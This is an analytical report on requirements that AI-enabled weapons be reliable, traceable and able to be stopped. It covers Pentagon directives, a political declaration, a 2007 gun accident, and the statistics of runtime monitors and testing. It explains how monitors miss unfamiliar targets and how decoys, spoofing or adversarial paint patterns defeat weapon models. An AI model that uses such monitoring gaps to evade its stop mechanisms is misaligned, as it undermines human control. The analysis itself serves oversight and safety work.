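# Reliability, traceability and shutdown requirements for AI-capable weapon systems

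## What the requirement says and which weapons it covers

An AI-capable weapon system is a weapon in which a learned model (software that derives its behaviour from example data) performs or supports a function such as finding, identifying, tracking or engaging targets. The United States and several dozen other governments have endorsed, in broadly the same words, a requirement that such weapons should be reliable in the uses their developers defined. They should also be traceable, so that qualified people can find out how they came to work as they do. And there should be a way to stop a weapon when it behaves in ways nobody intended, either by disengaging it (ending or preventing one engagement while the weapon stays in service) or by deactivating it (taking a function, a unit or a whole fleet out of operation).

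Suppose a brigade launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it and explodes. The target is a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drone arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and its image-recognition model starts to track an armoured ambulance instead. The scattering tanks in this hypothetical case come from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an analysis in an online journal of law and security policy. Reliability depends on whether anyone had tested the model on scattered vehicles and on ambulances. Traceability depends on whether an investigator could later discover, for example, that the training images contained hardly any ambulances. Shutdown requires that the operator can call off this dive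 and that the army can ground every other drone that carries the same model.

### Weapon categories

The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which is due for revision under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone has arguably met this definition since the early 1990s. According to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2022), the Harpy in its autonomous mode circles for up to nine hours, compares the emissions it detects with a stored library of enemy radars, and attacks the source of a match.

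An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The standard example is the defence of a warship or a base against a salvo of incoming missiles, where there may be no time for a person to approve each shot. The system selects targets and fires, while a crew member watches and can halt it. The Pentagon still classifies a weapon supervised in this way as autonomous. The popular shorthand of humans "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also uses, makes this easy to miss.

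A semi-autonomous system is a weapon intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A familiar example is the "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself toward an aircraft the pilot has chosen. A semi-autonomous system may find and track potential targets, rank the ones a person has selected, or time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

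Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous under the directive depends partly on the phrase "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a particular model of tank is not, and neither is any other general class of targets. An operator who tells a munition to destroy "tanks" has therefore not made the selection that a semi-autonomous weapon requires. The classification is harder when a formation breaks up after launch. Just Security finds it uncertain whether drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even inside the area the brigade sent them to search. Arguably the operator's original choice no longer covers what the drones are doing, and a weapon that was semi-autonomous at launch is now selecting its own targets.

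The word "intended" also matters, because the same machine can fall into either category depending on its settings and the procedures of the unit that flies it. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", which would make it operator-supervised. Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator must make the final call on each target, which would make it semi-autonomous. The category describes what a military lets a weapon do, so it is a poor guide to what the weapon could do if the restriction failed.

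The categories also do not depend on whether a weapon contains AI in the modern sense. The definitions do not mention machine learning, as CSIS points out. Some autonomous weapons need only traditional software, while a semi-autonomous missile may use a learned model to recognise its target. The requirement applies to weapons that use AI, whichever of the three categories they fall into.

Decision-support software proposes or ranks targets for people and does not itself apply force. The American example is the Maven Smart System, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) describes as software built for intelligence and targeting. The Pentagon made it a formal procurement programme in March 2026. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and this is usually read to exclude decision-support software. CSIS argues that the directive should cover it, because if software fuses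 the sensor feeds, picks the targets and assigns the munitions, then the software selects and engages the targets and the drone only carries out the order. This argument is sound for software that passes targets to weapons with nobody in between, but CSIS expects that arrangement soon and does not report it as current American practice. Where an officer still reviews each proposal, the existing distinction between advisory software and weapons makes more sense.

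### The principles of February 2020

The words "traceable", "reliable" and "governable" come from a list of five principles that Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted in February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technology experts chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had proposed them in October 2019. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also defines the other two. "Responsible" means that staff exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain answerable for the AI they develop and use. "Equitable" means that the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. All five principles apply to both combat and non-combat functions, so they cover the decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 excludes. The 2023 directive also repeats them in full for weapons.

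The **traceability** principle requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. This includes transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. Nearly everything on that list concerns how a system was developed, so an investigator of the ambulance case could cite it when asking for the training images. The list does not explicitly mention the drone's own video or its classification log.

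**Reliable.** AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test and assure its safety, security and effectiveness "within those defined uses across their entire life cycles". The principle therefore covers only those uses. The White House memorandum of 2026 similarly distinguishes reliability, which is performing as required "under given conditions", from robustness, which is keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. A munition that recognises tanks well in open desert, and that nobody has approved for use in villages, could satisfy the reliability principle and still fail badly in a village. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* (2019) had asked for tests of "robustness", but the Pentagon replaced the word with "effectiveness". For weapons, the gap is smaller than that change suggests, because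 the directive separately requires them to function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries and be robust enough to minimise failures.

The **governable** principle requires the department to design AI that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and also requires an ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A weapon can meet one requirement without meeting the other. For example, a drone that breaks off its dive whenever its model classifies the target with low confidence has some ability to avoid unintended harm, but nobody can call it back if it has no radio link after launch. An operator can stop a drone that has an abort button but no internal checks, but that drone can't avoid unintended harm on its own.

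The two duties also have different triggers. The first concerns consequences and the second concerns behaviour, so the second applies before any harm is done. A drone that has begun to track an ambulance, for example, is already displaying unintended behaviour. The second duty applies only to deployed systems, whereas developers have to build the first into a system from the start.

The Pentagon left open, apparently on purpose, whether a person or an automatic mechanism should stop the system. An early draft by the Board called only for an ability to "disengage or deactivate". According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, some members thought this left too much to chance, and the Board changed the text to call for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in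 check* (2019) reported that one member, the computer designer Danny Hillis, wanted a reliable off switch that either a person or an automatic mechanism could trigger. The Pentagon then removed the words "human or automated". In Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the differences from the Board's text to lawyers and maintained that its spirit had survived. The adopted sentence allows a switch in human hands, an automatic cut-off, or both, so it does not guarantee a human switch.

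The directive also requires a weapon system to complete its engagements within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Its controls must give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions.

### The Political Declaration

The United States proposed this language to other governments in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which is not legally binding. It presented the text at a summit in The Hague in February 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by 27 November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Much of the wording comes from the Pentagon, and the changes matter mostly in the clause on stopping a system.

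| Point | Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | Department of Defense, 2020 | *Political Declaration*, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable: who must understand or audit | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" | "relevant defense personnel" |
| Reliable: subject of the tests | safety, security, robustness | safety, security, effectiveness | the same as in 2020, plus checks on the safety features of systems that keep learning |
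| Governable: what the system should avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" | "unintended consequences" |
| Governable: how to stop it | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" |

The Pentagon's version makes stopping a misbehaving system a separate duty. The Declaration requires "appropriate safeguards" and uses "such as" to introduce detection and response as examples, with disengaging and deactivating as examples of a response. A government could therefore endorse the Declaration, field a munition that nobody can recall, and argue that its narrow search area and short flight time are sufficient safeguards.

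The nearest thing to an official commentary supports the same reading. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, go through the declaration paragraph by paragraph, and Shawn Steene is a Pentagon adviser who worked on it. They link the strictness of a safeguard to the seriousness of the failure it guards against, which would mean weapons need some of the strictest safeguards. Their example is an AI-enabled monitor that destroys a straying space rocket, which they favour because it reacts much faster than a person could. They read the clause as covering every military use of AI, including decision support, as well as unintended results of entirely lawful conduct. On traceability, they say the audit is only for a state's own defence staff and gives outsiders no right to inspect.

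### Life stages and the vocabulary of testing

Both texts refer to a system's whole life cycle, which for a weapon includes design, development, testing, fielding, modification and retirement. These stages overlap, and testing recurs in most of them. In the United States, the start of formal development and the start of fielding have legal consequences, and the Department of Defense defines both in the directive. Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B for the largest programmes, and for others after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. This definition applies however the military bought the weapon, so a prototype in operational use counts as fielded.

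Modification covers new hardware, new software and, for learned models, retraining on fresh data to keep up with a changing battlefield. Retraining may change the weapon's behaviour even if the program code stays the same. Retirement is the stage least written about. The directive's scope runs from design to employment and does not mention withdrawal from service, although the principle of reliability refers to "entire life cycles".

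The directive relies on three further terms without defining them, so this section gives them their ordinary engineering meanings. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. Validation checks that it does the job its users need in the conditions where they need it. If the specification for the loitering munition requires its model to label a set of test photographs correctly, verification establishes whether it does. Validation would reveal that the photographs show clean vehicles in sunlight, while the drone will have to identify muddy ones through smoke. Test and evaluation covers trials and analysis more broadly. Developmental testing helps engineers find and fix faults as they build. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an opponent who uses decoys and jamming.

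Much of the requirement is older than the current generation of AI. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already required developers to verify, validate and realistically test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and to test the software again after later changes to check that critical safety features had not degraded. The weapons also had to end an engagement or seek operator input if they could not finish in the intended time, and to give trained operators "traceable feedback on system status" and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The main additions in the 2020 principles were the audit of data sources and design records, testing tied to explicitly defined uses, and the extension of all these requirements to military AI that is not a weapon.

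## What counts as unintended performance

The duty to disengage or deactivate a weapon begins when the weapon shows "unintended behavior", so a military needs to know what that phrase covers. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not define the phrase, but it does define "failure" and "unintended engagement".

The directive defines a failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or an inability "to perform as intended or designed". It gives an open-ended list of causes: human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, cyber-attacks, supply chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), decoys, other enemy actions, and unanticipated battlefield situations. A weapon can therefore fail without a broken part and, because "perceived" degradation counts, perhaps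 without any real fault. For example, if a false warning leads a crew to shut down a working weapon, that arguably counts as a failure.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, covered only force "resulting in damage". The 2023 version drops those words, so it also covers force that causes no damage, such as a drone diving at an ambulance and missing.

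The directive's aim of minimising failures means reducing the likelihood and harm of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. The directive states that this does not mean "never engaging targets". In a line-by-line commentary, Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, points out that this language is new and that the Pentagon does not expect zero failures. That seems reasonable, since any weapon that fires could hit the wrong target. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but leaves a senior official to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

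An accepted error rate does not make the individual errors intended. Suppose tests show that a model mistakes one ambulance in 200 for a tank, and officials approve the weapon anyway. If the weapon then attacks an ambulance by mistake, the engagement is unintended even if such errors are no more frequent than officials accepted, because nobody meant to attack an ambulance.

### Six kinds of case

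The table applies these definitions to the loitering munition from the earlier example.

| Kind of case | Example | Closest cause on the directive's list | Unintended performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A steering motor jams and the drone veers into a village | Malfunctions, coding errors | Yes |
| Unfamiliar input | The model has seen few ambulances and labels one as a tank | Unanticipated situations | Yes |
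| Enemy deception or intrusion | The drone attacks a decoy, or a hacker redirects it | Spoofing, decoys, cyber-attacks | Yes |
| Interaction among systems | One drone reports a possible tank, another drone's software treats the report as confirmation, and both attack an ambulance | None by name | Yes, by the group |
| Operator misunderstanding | The operator expects the drone to ask before attacking, but its settings let it attack without asking | Human error, faulty human-machine interaction | Yes |
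| Wrong order | A commander mistakes a school for a barracks and the drone hits it as ordered | Human error | No |

The directive lists unanticipated battlefield situations as a cause of failure, which makes little sense unless a weapon can fail while every part works. This weakens the case of a manufacturer who might argue that a weapon given unfamiliar inputs has not failed "to perform as intended or designed" because nothing broke, the code ran as written, and the model did what its training had led it to do. The same weapon might still be reliable in the Pentagon's sense if its approved uses excluded places with ambulances.

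Performance caused by enemy deception counts as unintended because the relevant intentions are those of the weapon's own commanders and operators. Similarly, the 2026 White House memorandum defines "AI incident response" to cover both intentional and unintentional loss of performance, including malfunctions and adversarial attacks. Counting deception has the odd result that destroying a decoy is unintended performance. A drone that destroys a plywood tank has hurt nobody, but it has used force against an object that nobody meant to target. A military would learn little from a total that combined strikes on decoys with strikes on ambulances, so it should also record the severity of each event.

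The definition fits interactions among systems less well, because it refers to "the system" in the singular. If two drones from different companies pass their own tests but malfunction together, each company can truthfully report that its product worked. The directive probably covers this case, because it requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and its list of causes is not exhaustive. But the group produces the faulty behaviour, and grounding one drone may not end it.

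When an operator misunderstands the system, the machine may still operate exactly as set. It makes sense to count this as unintended performance because the directive treats the controls as part of what has to work. The controls must clearly indicate which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Different kinds of unintended performance can also overlap. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq after software misclassified the aircraft and crews trusted the result.

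The wrong order is the hardest case to classify. The weapon did what both its designers and its commander wanted. Whether the strike was an unintended engagement depends on how one describes the commander's intention, because the commander meant to hit that building but did not mean to hit a school. It is probably most useful to say that a mistaken order can cause an unintended engagement even when the weapon performs as intended. Repairing or grounding the drone would not prevent another such strike, because the error was in the intelligence.

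An exception arises if decision-support software proposed the school as a target and the officers using it wrongly assumed that its data were current. In that case the software performed in an unintended way, even though the drone did not. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, may be an example, if press reports of outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI are right. By contrast, a commander who knowingly orders an attack on a school commits a crime, but the weapon performs as intended, so a duty to stop weapons that behave in unintended ways does not protect against such an attack.

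### The Oerlikon gun accident of 2007

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured fifteen during an exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatla. Mosiuoa Lekota, the defence minister at the time, gave the official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, to fire at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. The gun on the far right stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung completely to the left and one barrel fired along the line of guns.

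The burst was too short for anyone to stop it, although reports of its length differ. Lekota's statement gives 15 to 20 rounds in under a second. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives an eighth of a second, and Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. Both articles attribute their figures to what the minister told parliament.

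The evidence that a computer caused the accident is poor, although discussions of autonomous weapons sometimes present it as a case of a computer killing soldiers. The gun had an electric mode, in which a computer kept the barrels within preset safety boundaries, but according to Lekota the crews were using the manual mode, in which they aimed at a target and then clamped the barrels in position. A military board of inquiry concluded that the cause was mechanical, a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). Engelbrecht reported that the police also ruled out a software fault.

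The board did find that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended redesigning and retesting the guns before the army accepted them back. Two days before the accident, another battery in the same exercise had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble, so successful firing had not revealed the weak part.

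The public findings do not establish why nothing stopped the gun from turning so far. Richard Young, who ran a defence electronics company, told Engelbrecht that the end-stops, which limit a gun's arc of fire and cut its power if it reaches the limit, were apparently not in place. Young thought this was negligence, but the board and the police found none. Outsiders could not check who was right. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008), the ministry thought it was unlikely to release the whole report. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, an opposition party was still asking a later defence minister about the safety pins that should have restricted the firing area.

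The accident is a clear example of unintended performance through malfunction, but it is weak evidence about AI. If Young was right about the end-stops, one would have blocked the swing whether a mechanical fault, a software error or a gunner had started it, which shows the value of a limit that works regardless of the cause.

### Why the intention has to be in writing

It was obvious that nobody at Lohatla meant to fire on the next gun. When a weapon chooses among targets, the intention is often less obvious. A monitor, whether an officer watching a screen or software on board, can detect a departure from intended behavior only if that behavior has been specified.

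Suppose the brigade orders the drone to attack the tanks in the formation photographed at 14:00, stay inside a four-by-three-kilometre box, finish by 14:40, make no attack within 100 metres of a medical vehicle or a civilian, and ask the operator if the formation scatters. This order covers the targets, the area, the time and the acceptable harm. The last instruction also resolves the question Just Security raised about scattered tanks. Without that instruction, neither the drone nor a later investigator could determine whether hunting for individual tanks followed the order or departed from it.

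Some of these limits are easier to check than others. A clock and a navigation receiver can check the time and area. Checking the target depends on the image model, which may itself be the source of the error. The limit on harm is the hardest to check because the camera may not show people inside a building.

The directive refers repeatedly to "commander and operator intentions". Since 2023, reviewers have also had to verify that an autonomous weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. Scharre considers this requirement an important addition. But the directive does not require commanders to record their intentions for each mission in a form that a monitor could use. It also does not explain what happens if the commander and the operator intended different things.

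A written order also makes it harder for officials to misrepresent afterwards what they intended. Without one, they could call an embarrassing strike a malfunction or claim that they had intended a lucky one.

The main objection is that a monitor with a rigid order would raise alarms over sensible adaptations, because battles change quickly and good officers leave their subordinates some discretion. This argument is strong for human units but weaker for a munition, which has no understanding of the mission beyond the limits and model that people loaded into it. Where there is a radio link, an instruction to consult the operator preserves some discretion.

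### How automatic monitoring works

The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, the directive requires, before fielding, a monitoring regime that can identify changes in the environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use. A team reviewing data once a month could meet that requirement, but catching a fault during a flight requires checks that run on the weapon or its control station. There are four common types of these checks.

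**Range checks** compare simple properties of the input, such as brightness, altitude or sensor temperature, with the values that engineers saw in testing. They take little computation and catch a dead camera or an unexpected night flight. They miss an ambulance in good light, because all the simple properties of that input are normal. Adding more checks also causes more false alarms. If each limit excludes the most extreme 1% of ordinary values, software that checks ten unrelated properties will reject about 10% of ordinary inputs (1 − 0.99^10).

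**Tests for unfamiliar data**, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection, try to flag images unlike those the model was trained on, such as an ambulance it never saw in training. The software scores how familiar each image looks, based for example on the model's confidence in its answer or on how far the image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. Engineers then choose a threshold. A common choice accepts 95% of familiar images, which means a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test's usefulness then depends on how many unfamiliar images it also accepts.

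Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 difficult photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, that had been given labels from its 1,000 categories but belong to none of them. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. They tested many combinations of image model and detection method, and every combination wrongly accepted at least 51% of the photographs as belonging to one of the categories. The best of the models trained to sort ImageNet's categories wrongly accepted 64.4%.

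These images are hard by design, since they had already fooled human labellers, and the error rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an earlier test set. But an armoured ambulance among tanks is also a hard case, so these images may be the more relevant test. The problem also persists in easier conditions. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) used 3.1 million images from a prototype industrial sorting machine, with constant lighting and a plain blue background. It tested 22 detection methods and concluded that the task remains unsolved even when the unfamiliar objects look very different from the familiar ones. Neither study used battlefield images, so the error rates for a weapon could be higher or lower.

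A weapon acts over time, so a late alarm may be useless. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on software agents that learn by trial and error, using nine kinds of artificially introduced anomaly. It measures the delay before detection as well as the error rates. It also counts the false alarms each detector raises when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalies. For one kind of anomaly, the detector with the best overall score did not have the fewest false alarms at that threshold. A buyer who looks only at overall scores could therefore choose a detector that raises more false alarms than an alternative.

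**Disagreement between sensors** can reveal an error that one sensor would miss. If the camera's model labels an object as a tank but the radar return is too small, the weapon can hold fire. Suppose each sensor mistakes 10% of ambulances for tanks. If their errors are independent, both will make this mistake for 1% of ambulances. If the same conditions fool both, the figure stays at 10%. A decoy with a tank's shape and a heater inside is meant to cause such a shared error. Healthy sensors also disagree at times, for example when smoke blocks the camera but not the radar, and this causes false alarms.

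**Geographic and time limits** are the simplest of the four to check. The software compares the weapon's position with the approved area and the clock with the deadline. Errors come mainly from the position estimate, which an enemy can disrupt by jamming or spoofing. The checks don't distinguish between targets inside the area, so a strike on an ambulance there would pass both. However, the limits restrict the damage from faults that the other checks miss.

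### False alarms when faults are rare

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if the faults it looks for are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 objects that the drones label as tanks is really something unfamiliar, such as an ambulance. The monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate and misses 64.4% of unfamiliar objects, like the best of the ImageNet-trained models in the study by Rozumnyi and colleagues, so it catches 35.6%. Out of 100,000 objects, the expected results are:

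| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Real tank | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an object is unfamiliar once the alarm has sounded:

P(unfamiliar | alarm) = (0.356 × 0.001) / (0.356 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.007

Only about one alarm in 140 is real. The absence of an alarm is not very reassuring either, because it only lowers the probability that the object is unfamiliar from 0.1% to about 0.07%.

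Even if the detector caught every unfamiliar object, only about 2% of its alarms would be real at the same 5% false-alarm rate. To make half the alarms real at the original detection rate, engineers would need to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.04%. With the same detector, they could only do that by moving the threshold, which would make it miss even more ambulances.

The result also depends heavily on where the drones fly. With the same monitor and threshold, about 44% of alarms would be real in a town where one in ten objects labelled as a tank is really something else. This makes it risky to apply laboratory figures in the field. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a study of thermal cameras that look for drones, reports the share of targets missed and the share of detections that are false. It calculates the second only in the tests that keep images without drones.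 That share would change with the proportion of empty images, even if the camera and software stayed the same.

Repeated checks make false alarms even more common. If the monitor examines 20 independent images per flight, about 64% of flights with no fault would have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^20). Successive video frames resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

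Whether this is tolerable depends on how the weapon responds to an alarm. If the drone holds fire at every alarm, the brigade gives up about 140 attacks on real tanks for each wrong attack it prevents. That may be acceptable to spare an ambulance if the drone is a loitering munition that can circle and look again. If a ship's defences held fire on 5% of real incoming missiles, the ship could sink, so the monitor would need a much more permissive threshold and would catch fewer mistakes.

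## What testing can show about reliability

A monitor that misses most ambulances and raises mostly false alarms can't make up for a weapon that often picks the wrong target. So before a military fields the weapon, it needs evidence that the weapon will rarely do this. Most of that evidence has to come from tests.

### What the tests measure

The White House memorandum distinguishes between reliability and robustness, and what a trial can show depends on which one it measures. If the army has approved the loitering munition only for open desert in daylight, trials in the desert at noon measure its reliability, and trials in a village at dusk measure its robustness. Reliability is easier to test because testers can sample from the written list of approved conditions, whereas nobody can list every circumstance outside them.

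Accuracy, the share of a model's answers that are correct on a particular set of examples, is narrower than reliability. If 99% of the vehicles in a test set are tanks and 1% are ambulances, a model that labels every vehicle a tank scores 99% but gets every ambulance wrong. Accuracy also leaves out the rest of the weapon. If the model is right 99% of the time and the steering and the fuse each work 98% of the time, all three work together about 95% of the time (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98), assuming their faults are unrelated.

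Safety is a separate property, which the Pentagon's system-safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, defines as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. No weapon could meet that definition literally, so the standard mostly deals with mishaps, which are events that cause unintentional harm. A drone that never attacks anything would cause few mishaps but would be useless as a weapon.

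A reliable weapon can still be used in an unlawful attack. A munition that hits the chosen building every time is reliable even if the building is a school. The Department of Defense directive therefore requires a legal review of each weapon in addition to the tests. Lawyers can learn from test results how often a weapon misidentifies vehicles, but they can't determine from those results alone whether a particular attack is legal.

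### The zero-failure test

The simplest way to demonstrate reliability is to run a fixed number of trials and accept the weapon only if none of them fails. If the weapon fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When that chance is small, a clean run is good evidence that the real failure rate is lower than p. To show this with confidence C, testers need enough trials that

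(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C, or equivalently n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 1% and a confidence of 95%, this gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so 299 trials are needed. A quick approximation is three divided by the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure (95% confidence) | Expected failures in 10,000 engagements at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 500 |
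| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 0.01 |

The 95% confidence level means that a weapon with a failure rate of 1% or more would complete all 299 trials without a failure at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the weapon has a 95% chance of being good enough. The real failure rate could be far below 1%, but an army with no other evidence can't rule out nearly 100 failures in 10,000 engagements, which is a lot if "failure" means an attack on the wrong object.

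Good weapons can also fail this test. A weapon that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a tenth of the failure rate that a 1% requirement allows, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Testers can allow one failure if they decide to in advance, but they then need 473 trials. If engineers fix the fault and start again, the earlier successes strictly shouldn't count, because the fix has changed the weapon.

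A small number of live firings provides limited evidence of reliability. If a weapon succeeds in all twenty test firings, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 14%. The directive requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" but doesn't specify a level. It ties the standard to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, which suggests that a weapon used near civilians should face a stricter test than one used over open sea.

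### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, that test conditions resemble the conditions of use, and that the weapon stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for learned models.

**Independence.** How much a test shows about reliability depends on what counts as an independent trial. Two days before the accident at Lohatla, eight guns fired at least 4,000 rounds between them without trouble. If each round were an independent trial, this would rule out a failure rate above about 0.075% per round. But the weak part was a pin in the gun, so the exercise amounted to eight trials, one per gun. Eight successes only rule out failure rates above 31%, and 21% of the army's guns turned out to have sheared pins.

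Learned models make this problem worse, because every drone in the fleet carries the same model. Firing 300 drones at the same tank in the same light is closer to one trial than to 300. Benchmarks can mislead in the same way. *AVID* (2026), a benchmark for telling small drones from birds, contains 32,040 pairs of visible and infrared frames. A detector that got every pair right would seem to have an error rate below 0.01%. But the frames come from only 115 videos, and neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. If each video counts as one trial, a perfect score rules out only error rates above 2.6%. The correct bound is somewhere between these two figures. The dataset records which video each frame came from, so researchers can at least avoid putting frames from the same video in both the training set and the test set.

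A model can do well on the images its developers chose and very badly on others. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) tested a detector called RPCANet on four collections of infrared images with tiny targets. The score measures how closely the pixels marked by the detector overlap with the real target, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. RPCANet scored 0.608, 0.543 and 0.291 on three commonly used collections, but 0.001 on the fourth, which shows tiny ships photographed from space. This is only one detector, and the fourth collection is drastically different from the others, so the result doesn't tell us how large a drop to expect in a typical deployment.

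Less extreme changes can still alter which model performs best. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested several families of detectors on two types of landmine photographed from drones and ground robots. The detectors ranked differently when the location, terrain or lighting changed, and larger models didn't consistently hold up better. An army that chose its detector using familiar images could miss the one that works best in the field. *SULAND v2* recommends testing in several unfamiliar settings, since they may differ from one another.

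An enemy who adapts makes the problem worse, because test statistics are averages over a set of conditions, and the enemy can make the worst of those conditions common. Suppose the munition's model fails to recognise tanks with one unusual paint pattern, and one tank in 1,000 has that pattern. Random trials would correctly estimate a failure rate of 0.1%. If the enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every tank, the failure rate approaches 100%, even though the weapon hasn't changed.

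A test result applies to the version that was tested, so it is weaker evidence about a model that has since been retrained. Some systems also change without anyone updating them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for agentic AI, software that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and a memory. The Pentagon launched such a system, Agent Network, in June 2026 to scan intelligence and present commanders with options. An agent that remembers past sessions may behave differently next week even if its code and model stay the same. Each of its steps also depends on the one before, so a small early variation can change the outcome.

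Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including the three discussed here. They argue that agentic AI weakens all eight. They inferred this from the properties of the systems and the test methods, and ran no trials. Their sources are public and mostly American, British or from NATO, so classified programmes may have solved some of the problems. The study excludes simpler learned models such as the munition's image recogniser, so for weapons it is most relevant to decision-support software and to future munitions that plan their own missions.

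### What different kinds of testing contribute

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends combining methods such as simulation, live testing, adversarial testing and formal verification, which each cover gaps left by the others.

Simulation is the only practical way to get millions of trials. Engineers can quickly vary the weather, the targets and the enemy's tactics, and they can stage events too dangerous to try for real, such as a drone mistaking an ambulance for a tank. *AVID*, for example, includes seven kinds of simulated image degradation at five levels of severity, and researchers can apply them to the visible image, the infrared image or both.

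But three million simulated flights without a failure only show that the weapon works in the simulator. If the simulated tanks are all clean, no number of flights will show how the weapon handles muddy ones. Engineers have to check the simulator against real flights, so the number and variety of real flights limit how far anyone should trust it. A common compromise is to combine live equipment with simulated forces, for example flying a real drone against targets that exist only in its software. That tests the real flight controls and computer, but not how the camera responds to a real target.

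Live trials include conditions that engineers forgot to simulate, such as dust on the lens or a loose connector. *AVID* gives an example of a problem with real sensors. In 16.3% of the 264 image pairs checked, the visible and infrared views were misaligned by more than the typical width of the target. Software that assumed the two views were aligned could compare a drone in one image with empty sky in the other. However, live trials are expensive, and a test range can offer only a small number of situations.

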